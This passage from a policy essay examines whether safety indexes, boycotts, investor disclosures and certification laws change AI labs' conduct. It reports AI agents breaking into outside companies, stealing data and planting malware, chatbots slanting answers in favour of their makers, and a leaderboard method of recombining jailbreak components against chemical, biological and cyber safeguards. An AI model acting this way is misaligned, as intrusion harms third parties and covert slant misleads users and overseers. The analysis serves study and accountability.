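| IIHS | People in the car, and car insurers | Car insurers | Tests of the finished car | None needed, as makers can't refuse | Car insurers, alongside federal standards |
| PIP | Patients | The manufacturer | Announced visits and documents | No legal sale in the EU | Health authorities, which left routine checks to the assessor |
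| Ali Enterprises | Workers | Normally the factory; other audits served the buyer | Short visits | Possible loss of orders | Little effective enforcement |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | The manufacturer, as employer | Complete, but findings stayed inside | No legal sale | The FAA, which relied on Boeing's staff |

Who bears the harm doesn't fully explain why certification worked in some cases and failed in others. Patients and air passengers use the product themselves, just as car buyers do, and Boeing had a great deal to lose from a crash. But a car buyer can look up how a particular model did in a crash, whereas a patient could learn only that an implant had a certificate.

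The penalty for refusing certification was heaviest in two of the failures, because PIP and Boeing could not legally sell their products without approval. This fits the earlier model of voluntary schemes, in which pressure brings firms in but does not make them comply. PIP joined and cheated because it expected to get away with it.

Who pays the certifier separates the successes from the failures better, though not perfectly. UL has stayed useful although manufacturers pay it, and the audits for KiK failed although the factory was not the client. It seems to matter more whether someone who would lose from a mistake can also notice it, as fire and car insurers could. TÜV Rheinland's insurers now face a bill of hundreds of millions of euros, but the claims arrived years after the audits, and the insurers covered the assessor rather than the implants. Plans to have insurers police AI developers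 would face the same problem with harms that take years to appear or to prove.

Regulators also oversaw two of the schemes that failed. The FAA and the European health authorities mostly relied on their assessors, so they missed what the assessors missed or withheld. The NRC kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants and could check what the companies told it. A regulator therefore adds more when it does some of the inspecting itself.

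Some of the contrast may come from measurement rather than from how the schemes were designed, because car safety is easier to measure than most things auditors inspect. Engineers can crash two identical cars in the same way and read the forces on the dummy, and years of accident records show whether those forces predict deaths. This is probably much of the reason IIHS could change car designs so quickly, and AI safety has no test of similar quality. But poor measurement can't explain the failures. A laboratory could have identified PIP's gel, anyone can check whether a door is locked, and Boeing had timed its pilot. In each case the fact was easy to establish, but nobody both established it and passed it to someone who would act.

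Shared liability is the main rival explanation for INPO. If a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance will pay, federal law makes every reactor operator in the country contribute. Each company therefore had a financial stake in how the others ran their plants, much as Friedman proposes for AI labs. But Congress introduced shared liability in 1975, and the companies founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, so liability alone didn't produce it. It may still have made INPO stricter. After Bhopal, chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, but they had no shared liability, and Responsible Care was much weaker. Nuclear operators could also share their mistakes without helping a competitor, because most of them sold power in separate territories, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers.

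INPO's record may also be partly luck. If a mediocre inspection system allowed one meltdown in the United States every 50 years on average, the chance of none in the 47 years since Three Mile Island would still be about 39%. The absence of a second meltdown is therefore weak evidence that INPO works. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, because they happen often enough to show a trend.

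## How AI labs have responded to safety scores and their own pledges

The best-known grades for AI labs come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Since the first edition came out in December 2024, the labs have rewritten many of the policies that the index grades. The four editions therefore give a rough record of how labs behave when an outsider scores them without their consent.

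### How the index is made

The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

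Every domain has the same weight, however many indicators it contains. If reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators for less than 2%. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company earned more than a D+ in that domain, which is one reason no company has ever received more than a C+ overall.

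### Four editions of grades

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
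| xAI | D− | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Some of the early improvement may come from changes to the index. The first edition had 42 indicators and the second had 33, and the review panel also changed. The last two editions are easier to compare because the July 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators and most of the reviewers from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It added two indicators, one on how companies handle serious incidents and one on military use of AI.

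Among the eight companies in both these editions, only Meta's score rose, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from just above the C+ cutoff to just below it, and the July 2026 report prints both grades for the company in different places.

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework and tested its models more widely. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and its grades dropped from D to F for governance and from C to D for information sharing. Reviewers criticised it over the sexualised images Grok had made of real people, but this explains little of the fall because xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025.

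Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the latest survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. This fits the unravelling argument, in which the worst firms stay silent because they have the most to hide. But answering the survey also raises a company's score, because it counts as an indicator and gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, the best of the silent companies, by only 0.01. The four silent companies evidently accepted the bad impression that not answering creates.

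### Pledges to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of capability to the protections each level required. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy without the promise to stop or delay (Anthropic 2026). The new text, as quoted in the July 2026 index, commits Anthropic to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it can continue if it thinks its competitors are close behind.

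The new policy is stricter about reporting. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. If its case for going ahead rests mainly on competitors posing similar or greater risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve, but none of these requirements obliges the company to stop.

The Future of Life Institute reports that three other labs weakened or dropped similar pledges:

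- OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already create. It must say so publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its own safeguards more protective than theirs. The framework still calls for a halt to development at its highest level of danger, so OpenAI has weakened its pledge rather than dropped it.
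- Google DeepMind's version of April 2026 has, in the institute's judgement, effectively voided the earlier commitments to pause. An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before a release, but the framework does not make clear which body has the final say.
- Meta has also retreated, according to the institute, which gives less detail. Under its April 2026 framework the Chief AI Officer approves releases, and the text does not say whether the board can stop one.

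Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a lab that stops on its own may achieve nothing or make matters worse.

Suppose a careful lab adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its careless rival adds three. If the careful lab stops, it removes its one point. But if the rival then hires the careful lab's staff, wins its customers and speeds up, so that it adds five points, the total rises from four to five. The pause would have reduced the total if the rival's added risk had grown by less than one point. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the lab that estimates them makes more money if it concludes that it should carry on.

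People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that the policy always allowed revisions and specifically warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong objects that the policy read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional is a massive change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. Even if the defence is right about the wording, the pledge could do little to bind the company, because a lab can remove such a promise as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome.

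Anthropic's overall score in the index barely changed after the retreat, moving from 2.67 to 2.66, so a reader who looked only at that score would not have known that the company had given up its central promise. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. Reviewers gave it credit for detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. OpenAI's grade in the same domain stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

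### Whether the index changes conduct

The index covers nearly all the leading labs, so there is no comparison group to show how they would have behaved without it. For example, when the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) came out, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later Anthropic had published one too. The index may have prompted this, but California had meanwhile passed a law that requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to publish a safety framework. The same law could explain Meta's fuller safety framework. The institute notes that labs updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

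Many of the indicators assess companies' documents. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a lab that discloses little is doing little. Conduct can differ widely from what the documents say, as with whistleblowing, where reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Other indicators, such as safety benchmark results and the record of serious incidents, are closer to measuring conduct, but the institute warns that benchmarks miss much of the real harm.

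The publisher also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another concerns its stance on safety regulation, so a lab can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The effect on the total is probably small. The labs do not choose or pay the reviewers, so the index avoids the main problem with credit ratings. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so sceptics can check the grades against it, but it does not publish each reviewer's grades.

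The labs' public replies have mostly been brief. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that the index did not account for all its safety work. This is a reasonable complaint about any grade based largely on public information, although a company can address it by publishing more. Reuters reported that xAI responded to the December 2025 edition with what seemed to be an automatic message accusing the media of lying.

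### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University, scores companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover topics such as where a company got its training data and how people use its models. In October 2023 the researchers scored ten companies from public information, and the average was 37 out of 100.

For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports on themselves, and 14 agreed. The average score rose to 58. Much of the increase came from information that companies released during the process, with each disclosing something new on about 17 questions on average. This is the best-documented response to any of the general indexes. The companies could see which answers would earn a point, and often they only had to publish something they already knew. The developers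 that took part were probably the most willing to disclose, so their average is a weaker guide to the industry as a whole.

The gain did not last, and in December 2025 the average for 13 companies was about 40. The researchers had made the questions more demanding and added companies that shared little, so the fall doesn't mean each firm became more secretive. But it suggests companies had not got into the habit of disclosing more each year. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company can earn points by clearly describing a dangerous practice.

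### Tests of individual models

A score for a single model can avoid some of these problems, because anyone with access to the model can test it without relying on what the company says about it. The non-profit research group FAR.AI published such a test on 29 July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers aimed to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

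The researchers broke known attacks into their basic parts, wrote software that recombined them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. They found no such attack on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The other two were cheap to break, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest. FAR.AI warns that a model that passes may still be unsafe, since the test covers only a sample of possible attacks.

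A large safety gap between models matters more than it would for most products. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the public is only as safe as the least safe capable model available. An improvement at Anthropic does little to protect people if an attacker can use Grok to harm them. The leaderboard therefore helps most if it gets the lowest-scoring companies to improve.

It has several features that seem to have helped other scores work. It names each product and identifies a particular fault, and FAR.AI says that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based on those defences, and it kept some attacks secret, which makes it harder for a company to prepare only for the test. But the people who could be harmed are mostly not the companies' customers, so customers are unlikely to press for improvements.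 FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

FAR.AI's web page *Model Evaluation* says the group's earlier testing helped several developers improve their safeguards. It credits tests before and after release, some of which may have been private, so the improvements don't show that publishing a ranking leads developers to improve. The 2018 audit of face-analysis products is still the best evidence that publicly naming AI companies leads them to fix a fault.

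Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026, too recently for labs to have responded. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The tests include harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Refusals count for more than helpful answers because almost everyone condemns the harms in question.

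Artificial Analysis's index may interest customers more than FAR.AI's does. A business that builds a chatbot for the public wants it to refuse to give instructions for self-harm but still answer innocent questions. However, the first version of the index leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and those that depend heavily on context, such as privacy. Nvidia and Microsoft helped to develop its list of risks, with support from about two dozen other organisations, some of which make AI models. Their help may have made the index more useful to buyers, but it also let companies that Artificial Analysis could score influence what counts as a risk. Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open ones without separate safety filters, to reflect how a determined attacker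 would use them.

### What companies tell investors about AI risks

A company can rewrite its own pledge or leave a survey blank, but it can be legally liable if it misleads investors about its risks. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies' securities filings warn about the kinds of AI harm that later occur.

They collected incidents from three public databases and sorted them into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and disinformation. They sorted the warnings in 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same types. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company mentioned the relevant type of risk in its latest filings before the event and in its next regular report.

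| | Company had disclosed the risk type before | Company had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings already warned about. In the same month, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but neither Alphabet's earlier filing nor its next one mentioned that type of harm.

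The disclosure rate was 67% for system failures but only 2% for harm to society at large (four of 169 incidents). Disclosure of other risks has grown quickly since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The share of all incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and offensive content aimed at social groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, but for harm to society it fell only from 99% to 96%.

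Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote about risks. Companies that had not mentioned a risk before an incident added it afterwards in only 9% of cases. Those that had already mentioned it usually left the passage alone or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident. Only 23 incidents led to new wording that referred to the product, technology or harm involved.

Allmendinger and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to classify the incidents and passages. Its classifications closely matched a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Two people checked 94 of the matches and accepted 89. But almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so "disclosed" often means a vague warning. Even with seven broad risk categories instead of 24, companies would have missed 42% of incidents.

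A company that lists many risks will have warned of many of its incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. Earlier warnings covered 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society in the shuffled data, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Companies therefore warn about system failures only a little more often than chance, while the lack of warnings about harms to society is far too consistent to be chance. The same gap appears within single companies. Microsoft, for example, had warned of 60% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

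The databases depend on news coverage, so they overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. Company size may also explain some omissions, because an incident that would alarm a small company's investors can be too minor to matter to Alphabet's.

The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Harm to society may cost a company nothing, or it may cost something that the company fails to report. The first seems more likely, because people who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can complain, sue or leave, and companies now warn investors about those risks much more often. People misled by false news can rarely show which company was responsible or claim compensation from it.

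## What customers, staff, investors and governments did after AI controversies

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic let a deadline pass rather than accept the Pentagon's terms for using its AI, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day. Many ChatGPT users objected, and several data companies recorded what those users did next, so the episode is a good test of whether customers who disapprove of a lab leave it, and whether they stay away.

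### The QuitGPT boycott

A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. About 17,000 people had pledged to cancel or said they already had.

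After the Pentagon deal, the campaign published much larger totals, which also counted people who had not cancelled. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that a figure of 1.5 million included anyone who had shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* describes a later figure of 2.5 million similarly. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, however, the organisers claimed 4.5 million supporters but only a little over 200,000 cancellations. The interviewers had not verified either number.

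Even if the estimate is right, the direct cost was small. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers, so 200,000 is 0.4% of them. At $20 a month each, they would have paid $48 million a year, about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a hypothetical loss of 10 million users, one in 20 of them paying. That would cost OpenAI $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Both calculations leave out free users, who have been worth more to OpenAI since it began showing them adverts.

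App data give a better idea of how many people reacted and for how long. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that on 28 February Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a fourfold rise would still mean only four in 1,000. New downloads in the United States fell by 13% that day and by another 5% the next, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

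The backlash against ChatGPT lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (2026), by Sensor Tower, which also supplied the earlier figures, found that weekly deletions peaked between 9 and 15 March at about three times their average. Many of the people who left appeared to switch to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. But ChatGPT had by then regained first place from Claude in Apple's US app ranking, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) called the backlash short-lived. The ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so an app can lead it while unusually many existing users are leaving.

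The boycott may have changed OpenAI's conduct even though it did the company little harm. Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company should not have rushed the deal, and announced an amendment to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) says the new safeguards left obvious loopholes. Journalists had also criticised the contract, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to customers.

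It is also unclear what the customers were punishing. Autonomous weapons would mostly endanger strangers, but surveillance of Americans could affect the users themselves, many of whom had told ChatGPT private things. Some were protesting against the Trump administration. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found people citing Brockman's $25 million gift to a group that supports Donald Trump. A lab that puts strangers at risk without involving a divisive politician might provoke much less anger.

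### ChatGPT's share of a growing market

By 31 May, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4%, from more than 50% at the start of the year. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, mentions the boycott among OpenAI's troubles that year. But at about the same time, ChatGPT passed one billion monthly app users, up 62%, or roughly 380 million, from a year earlier. Its share fell because rivals grew faster. Claude's monthly users rose by 640%, from a much lower starting point.

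Earlier figures from the data company Apptopia show that ChatGPT was also losing market share well before the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026) reported them in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* three weeks before OpenAI signed.

| Share of the market | ChatGPT | Google Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Apptopia, January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
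| Sensor Tower, 31 May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | Grouped with other small assistants |

Apptopia counts only app users, while Sensor Tower also counts web users, so the last two rows don't show that ChatGPT recovered. They do show that it lost about 24 percentage points in a year without a boycott. Google had released a much better model and a popular image generator, and it builds Gemini into Android phones, so competition between products probably explains most of ChatGPT's decline.

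An assistant's share can fall without any users leaving. Suppose ten people use only ChatGPT, and five of them start using Gemini as well. If share is calculated by dividing each assistant's users by the sum of all assistants' users, ChatGPT's drops from 100% to 67%, although all ten still use it. Apptopia found that one in five AI users used more than one app.

The evidence that the dispute helped Claude is stronger. Sensor Tower puts Claude's US market share at nearly 14% in May 2026, up from 4.4% a year earlier, so the gain outlasted the week of protest. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest rise in paid subscriptions to late January and February, mostly before OpenAI signed its contract. It draws on card payments by about 28 million Americans. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was already in the news by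 then, but so were its new products and a Super Bowl advert mocking the adverts in ChatGPT. The dispute probably sped up a shift that had already begun.

The table also includes a case of harm to outsiders. Grok's share reached its highest recorded level in January 2026, soon after users began using it to make sexualised images of real people. The scandal may have driven some users away while other features attracted many more, but any customers who left over the images were too few to stop the app from growing.

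### How much a lost customer is worth

AI customers can easily switch providers, which makes a boycott more likely to work. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of card payments by 174 million consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. Consumers increasingly saw the services as close substitutes, and switching rose sharply when a company released a major new model.

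Low loyalty also makes each customer less valuable, which weakens the threat to leave. If 45% of subscribers stay each year, a new one who pays $20 a month brings in about $436 before leaving. If 20% stay, the figure is $300, and at 91%, a typical rate for software sold to businesses, it would be nearly $2,700. (These sums assume a constant rate and ignore interest.) In Klein and Leffler's terms, the future premium that keeps a firm honest is small, because most of the customers who leave in protest would soon have left anyway. A lab that loses customers over a scandal can also win many of them back with a better model.

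Business customers may respond differently because moving their software from one model to another takes work. They have more to lose from an unreliable supplier, but a boycott aimed at people with $20 subscriptions doesn't reach them directly.

### What users trust and what they would pay for

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June, three months after the boycott peaked. Zou works at Profound, a marketing-technology firm, and recruited the participants through an online panel. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

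Claude did best on trust. Among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. But people who knew of Claude without using it were much less impressed, even after months of favourable publicity for Anthropic:

| Ranked among their three most trusted assistants by | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| People who know of it but don't use it | 54% | 41% |
| Its users | About 78% | 76% |

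Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it rather than through its reputation. If so, a lab can't expect careful conduct to earn it much trust from people who don't use its products. But the survey covers only one point in time, and people who admired Anthropic's stand may have started using Claude because of it. They would then count as users, and the remaining non-users would be less impressed by the stand.

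The survey also included an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical subscriptions. They would pay about $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%. All three features protect the user, and Zou did not test what people would pay for a lab that is more careful with people other than its users.

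Even on privacy, which affects them directly, users often don't act on their concerns. More than 80% worried about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for better privacy. Users who knew the policy took more steps to protect themselves. Knowing it predicted those steps more strongly than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did, although people who care about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy. Far fewer users are likely to have read a lab's frontier safety framework than to know whether it trains on their conversations.

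### Chatbots' answers about their own makers

Users who want to know whether a lab has behaved badly may ask its chatbot. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat the companies that made them leniently. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss the stories, using 25 different prompts. Some prompts asked how the user should change their dealings with the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

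A model may give favourable answers about every company, and some scandals are milder than others, so the test has to account for both. Suppose favourable answers score 1 and unfavourable ones 0. On stories about its own maker, a model averages 0.60, while other companies' models average 0.45. On the remaining stories, all the models average 0.50. The model's partiality is then 0.15, because it scores 0.15 higher than the others on stories about its maker and the same as them on the rest.

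| Company | Partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No reliable effect |

The effects on any one answer are small, equivalent to about 0.6 points for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI on the five-point scale that the scoring models used. A user would not notice this in a single conversation, but a popular chatbot can repeat the same slant to millions of people. In an extreme example, Claude considered a customer's complaint that Anthropic had taken more than a month to deal with a billing problem, and advised, "Keep your subscription."

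Finke and Casper don't know what causes the slant. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or it might produce the slant by accident, for example by training on documents its employees wrote. They also consider whether models could develop such a goal without anyone intending it. In its published instructions for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be careful about harming the company's reputation through its own actions, which might also affect how Claude discusses the news.

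The newest models from the four companies favoured their makers the least. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. The study didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Still, it found this bias in some of the most widely used products, and a customer who relies on one of them for advice about its maker is less likely to leave.

### Staff and OpenAI's exit agreements

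Employees know more about a lab's conduct than its customers do. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Such an agreement protects a firm's reputation by making misconduct harder to discover, whether it harms customers or other people.

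After the report, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and called the terms embarrassing. Within days OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. Reputation should work well in a case like this, because the agreement harmed staff directly and future recruits had an obvious reason to care about it.

It is harder to establish whether the affair did OpenAI lasting harm. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling future AI, resigned that month, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. But people change jobs for pay, colleagues and interesting work as well as principle, and Anthropic was growing fast.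 OpenAI still grew from fewer than 1,000 employees in 2023 to several thousand.

Staff don't always use their power to demand more caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them owned equity in the company, so they shared some interests with its investors.

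### The Pentagon's response to Anthropic

The boycott of OpenAI grew after a customer, the Pentagon, punished Anthropic for being too cautious. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the work to OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, values the deal at up to $200 million.

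New subscribers could have made up for the loss of the contract. If each brings in $300 to $436, Anthropic would need about 460,000 to 670,000 of them to match the contract's maximum value. But the label could cost Anthropic much more than one contract, because companies that supply the armed forces may decide using Claude is too risky for their business. Anthropic sued to remove the label, and more than 30 people who work in the industry filed a brief supporting the company.

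In the earlier model of voluntary schemes, a good score always had some value to the firm. The Pentagon dispute shows that a good score can hurt the firm with some customers. A promise not to build certain weapons benefits the people they might be used on, who pay nothing for it, but is a disadvantage to an army that wants them. A lab with many such customers could lose money by being careful, even if the public admires it.

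The dispute is a mixed example of restraint, because Anthropic never objected to military work in general. Pearl suggests that the company's heroic reputation was somewhat unearned. The government's punishment was also incomplete. TechSpot cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, so officials, like consumers, seem to find it hard to give up a product they need.

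### After the break-in at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and that nobody had noticed at the time.

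The second disclosure made it harder for customers to punish OpenAI. Someone who left for Anthropic after the first announcement soon learned that Anthropic had had a similar failure. When the main suppliers share a fault, customers can avoid it only by giving up the product or accepting a weaker one. Freedman and Hadfield, who run or advise on efforts to create independent checks on AI and so have a stake in the argument, also point out that the public knew about these incidents only because the labs chose to reveal them. This is a real problem, because a lab has less reason to search its records for the next incident if customers and investors react strongly to each disclosure.

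The effect on investors is especially hard to measure. QuitGPT's organisers claim that their boycott reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no share price to base this on. Their figure is about 31 times the $48 million a year in lost subscriptions. OpenAI's revenue and funding since the break-in don't isolate the effect either, because both also depend on new models, prices and competition from Google and Anthropic.

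California's lawsuit of 16 November is a clearer consequence, but it is legal rather than reputational. This fits the stock-market studies, in which firms that harmed outsiders lost little on average beyond their legal penalties. The case could still damage OpenAI's reputation later. If it goes to trial, lawyers may make internal messages and test records public. Business customers would then learn how OpenAI supervises the agents they let into their networks.

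## Laws and proposals that attach consequences to AI certification

A safety score can fail to change a lab's conduct because the lab refuses to be assessed, picks a lenient assessor, or faces no action from anyone who reads the result. A government can require an assessment, control who carries it out, or attach money and legal rights to the result. Several American bills and one European law do at least one of these, but as of December 2026, no American law requires a lab to hire a government-licensed verifier.

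### Licensed private verifiers

Most of the American bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains the underlying idea, called regulatory markets, which Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government decides what result it wants, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Several licensed firms then work out how to test for this and compete for AI companies' business. Each AI company must choose and pay one of these firms or face penalties.

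Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposed a voluntary certification system called private governance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that Fathom, a non-profit, turned the proposal into model legislation. Under that legislation, a lab would select and pay its own verifier, and a certificate would protect the lab from lawsuits over harm its models cause. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered similar protection to developers that met the standards of a private body approved by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2025–26 session.

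A liability shield gives a lab a reason to seek certification even if its customers don't care, but it also removes one of the few things that make harm to outsiders expensive for the lab. Suppose a lab expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, and safeguards costing $40 million would halve that. Without a certificate, the lab buys the safeguards. If a lenient verifier charges $5 million for a certificate that removes the liability, the lab has no financial reason to buy them. The riskiest labs have the most liability to escape, so a lightly checked scheme would appeal most to them, much as Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters.

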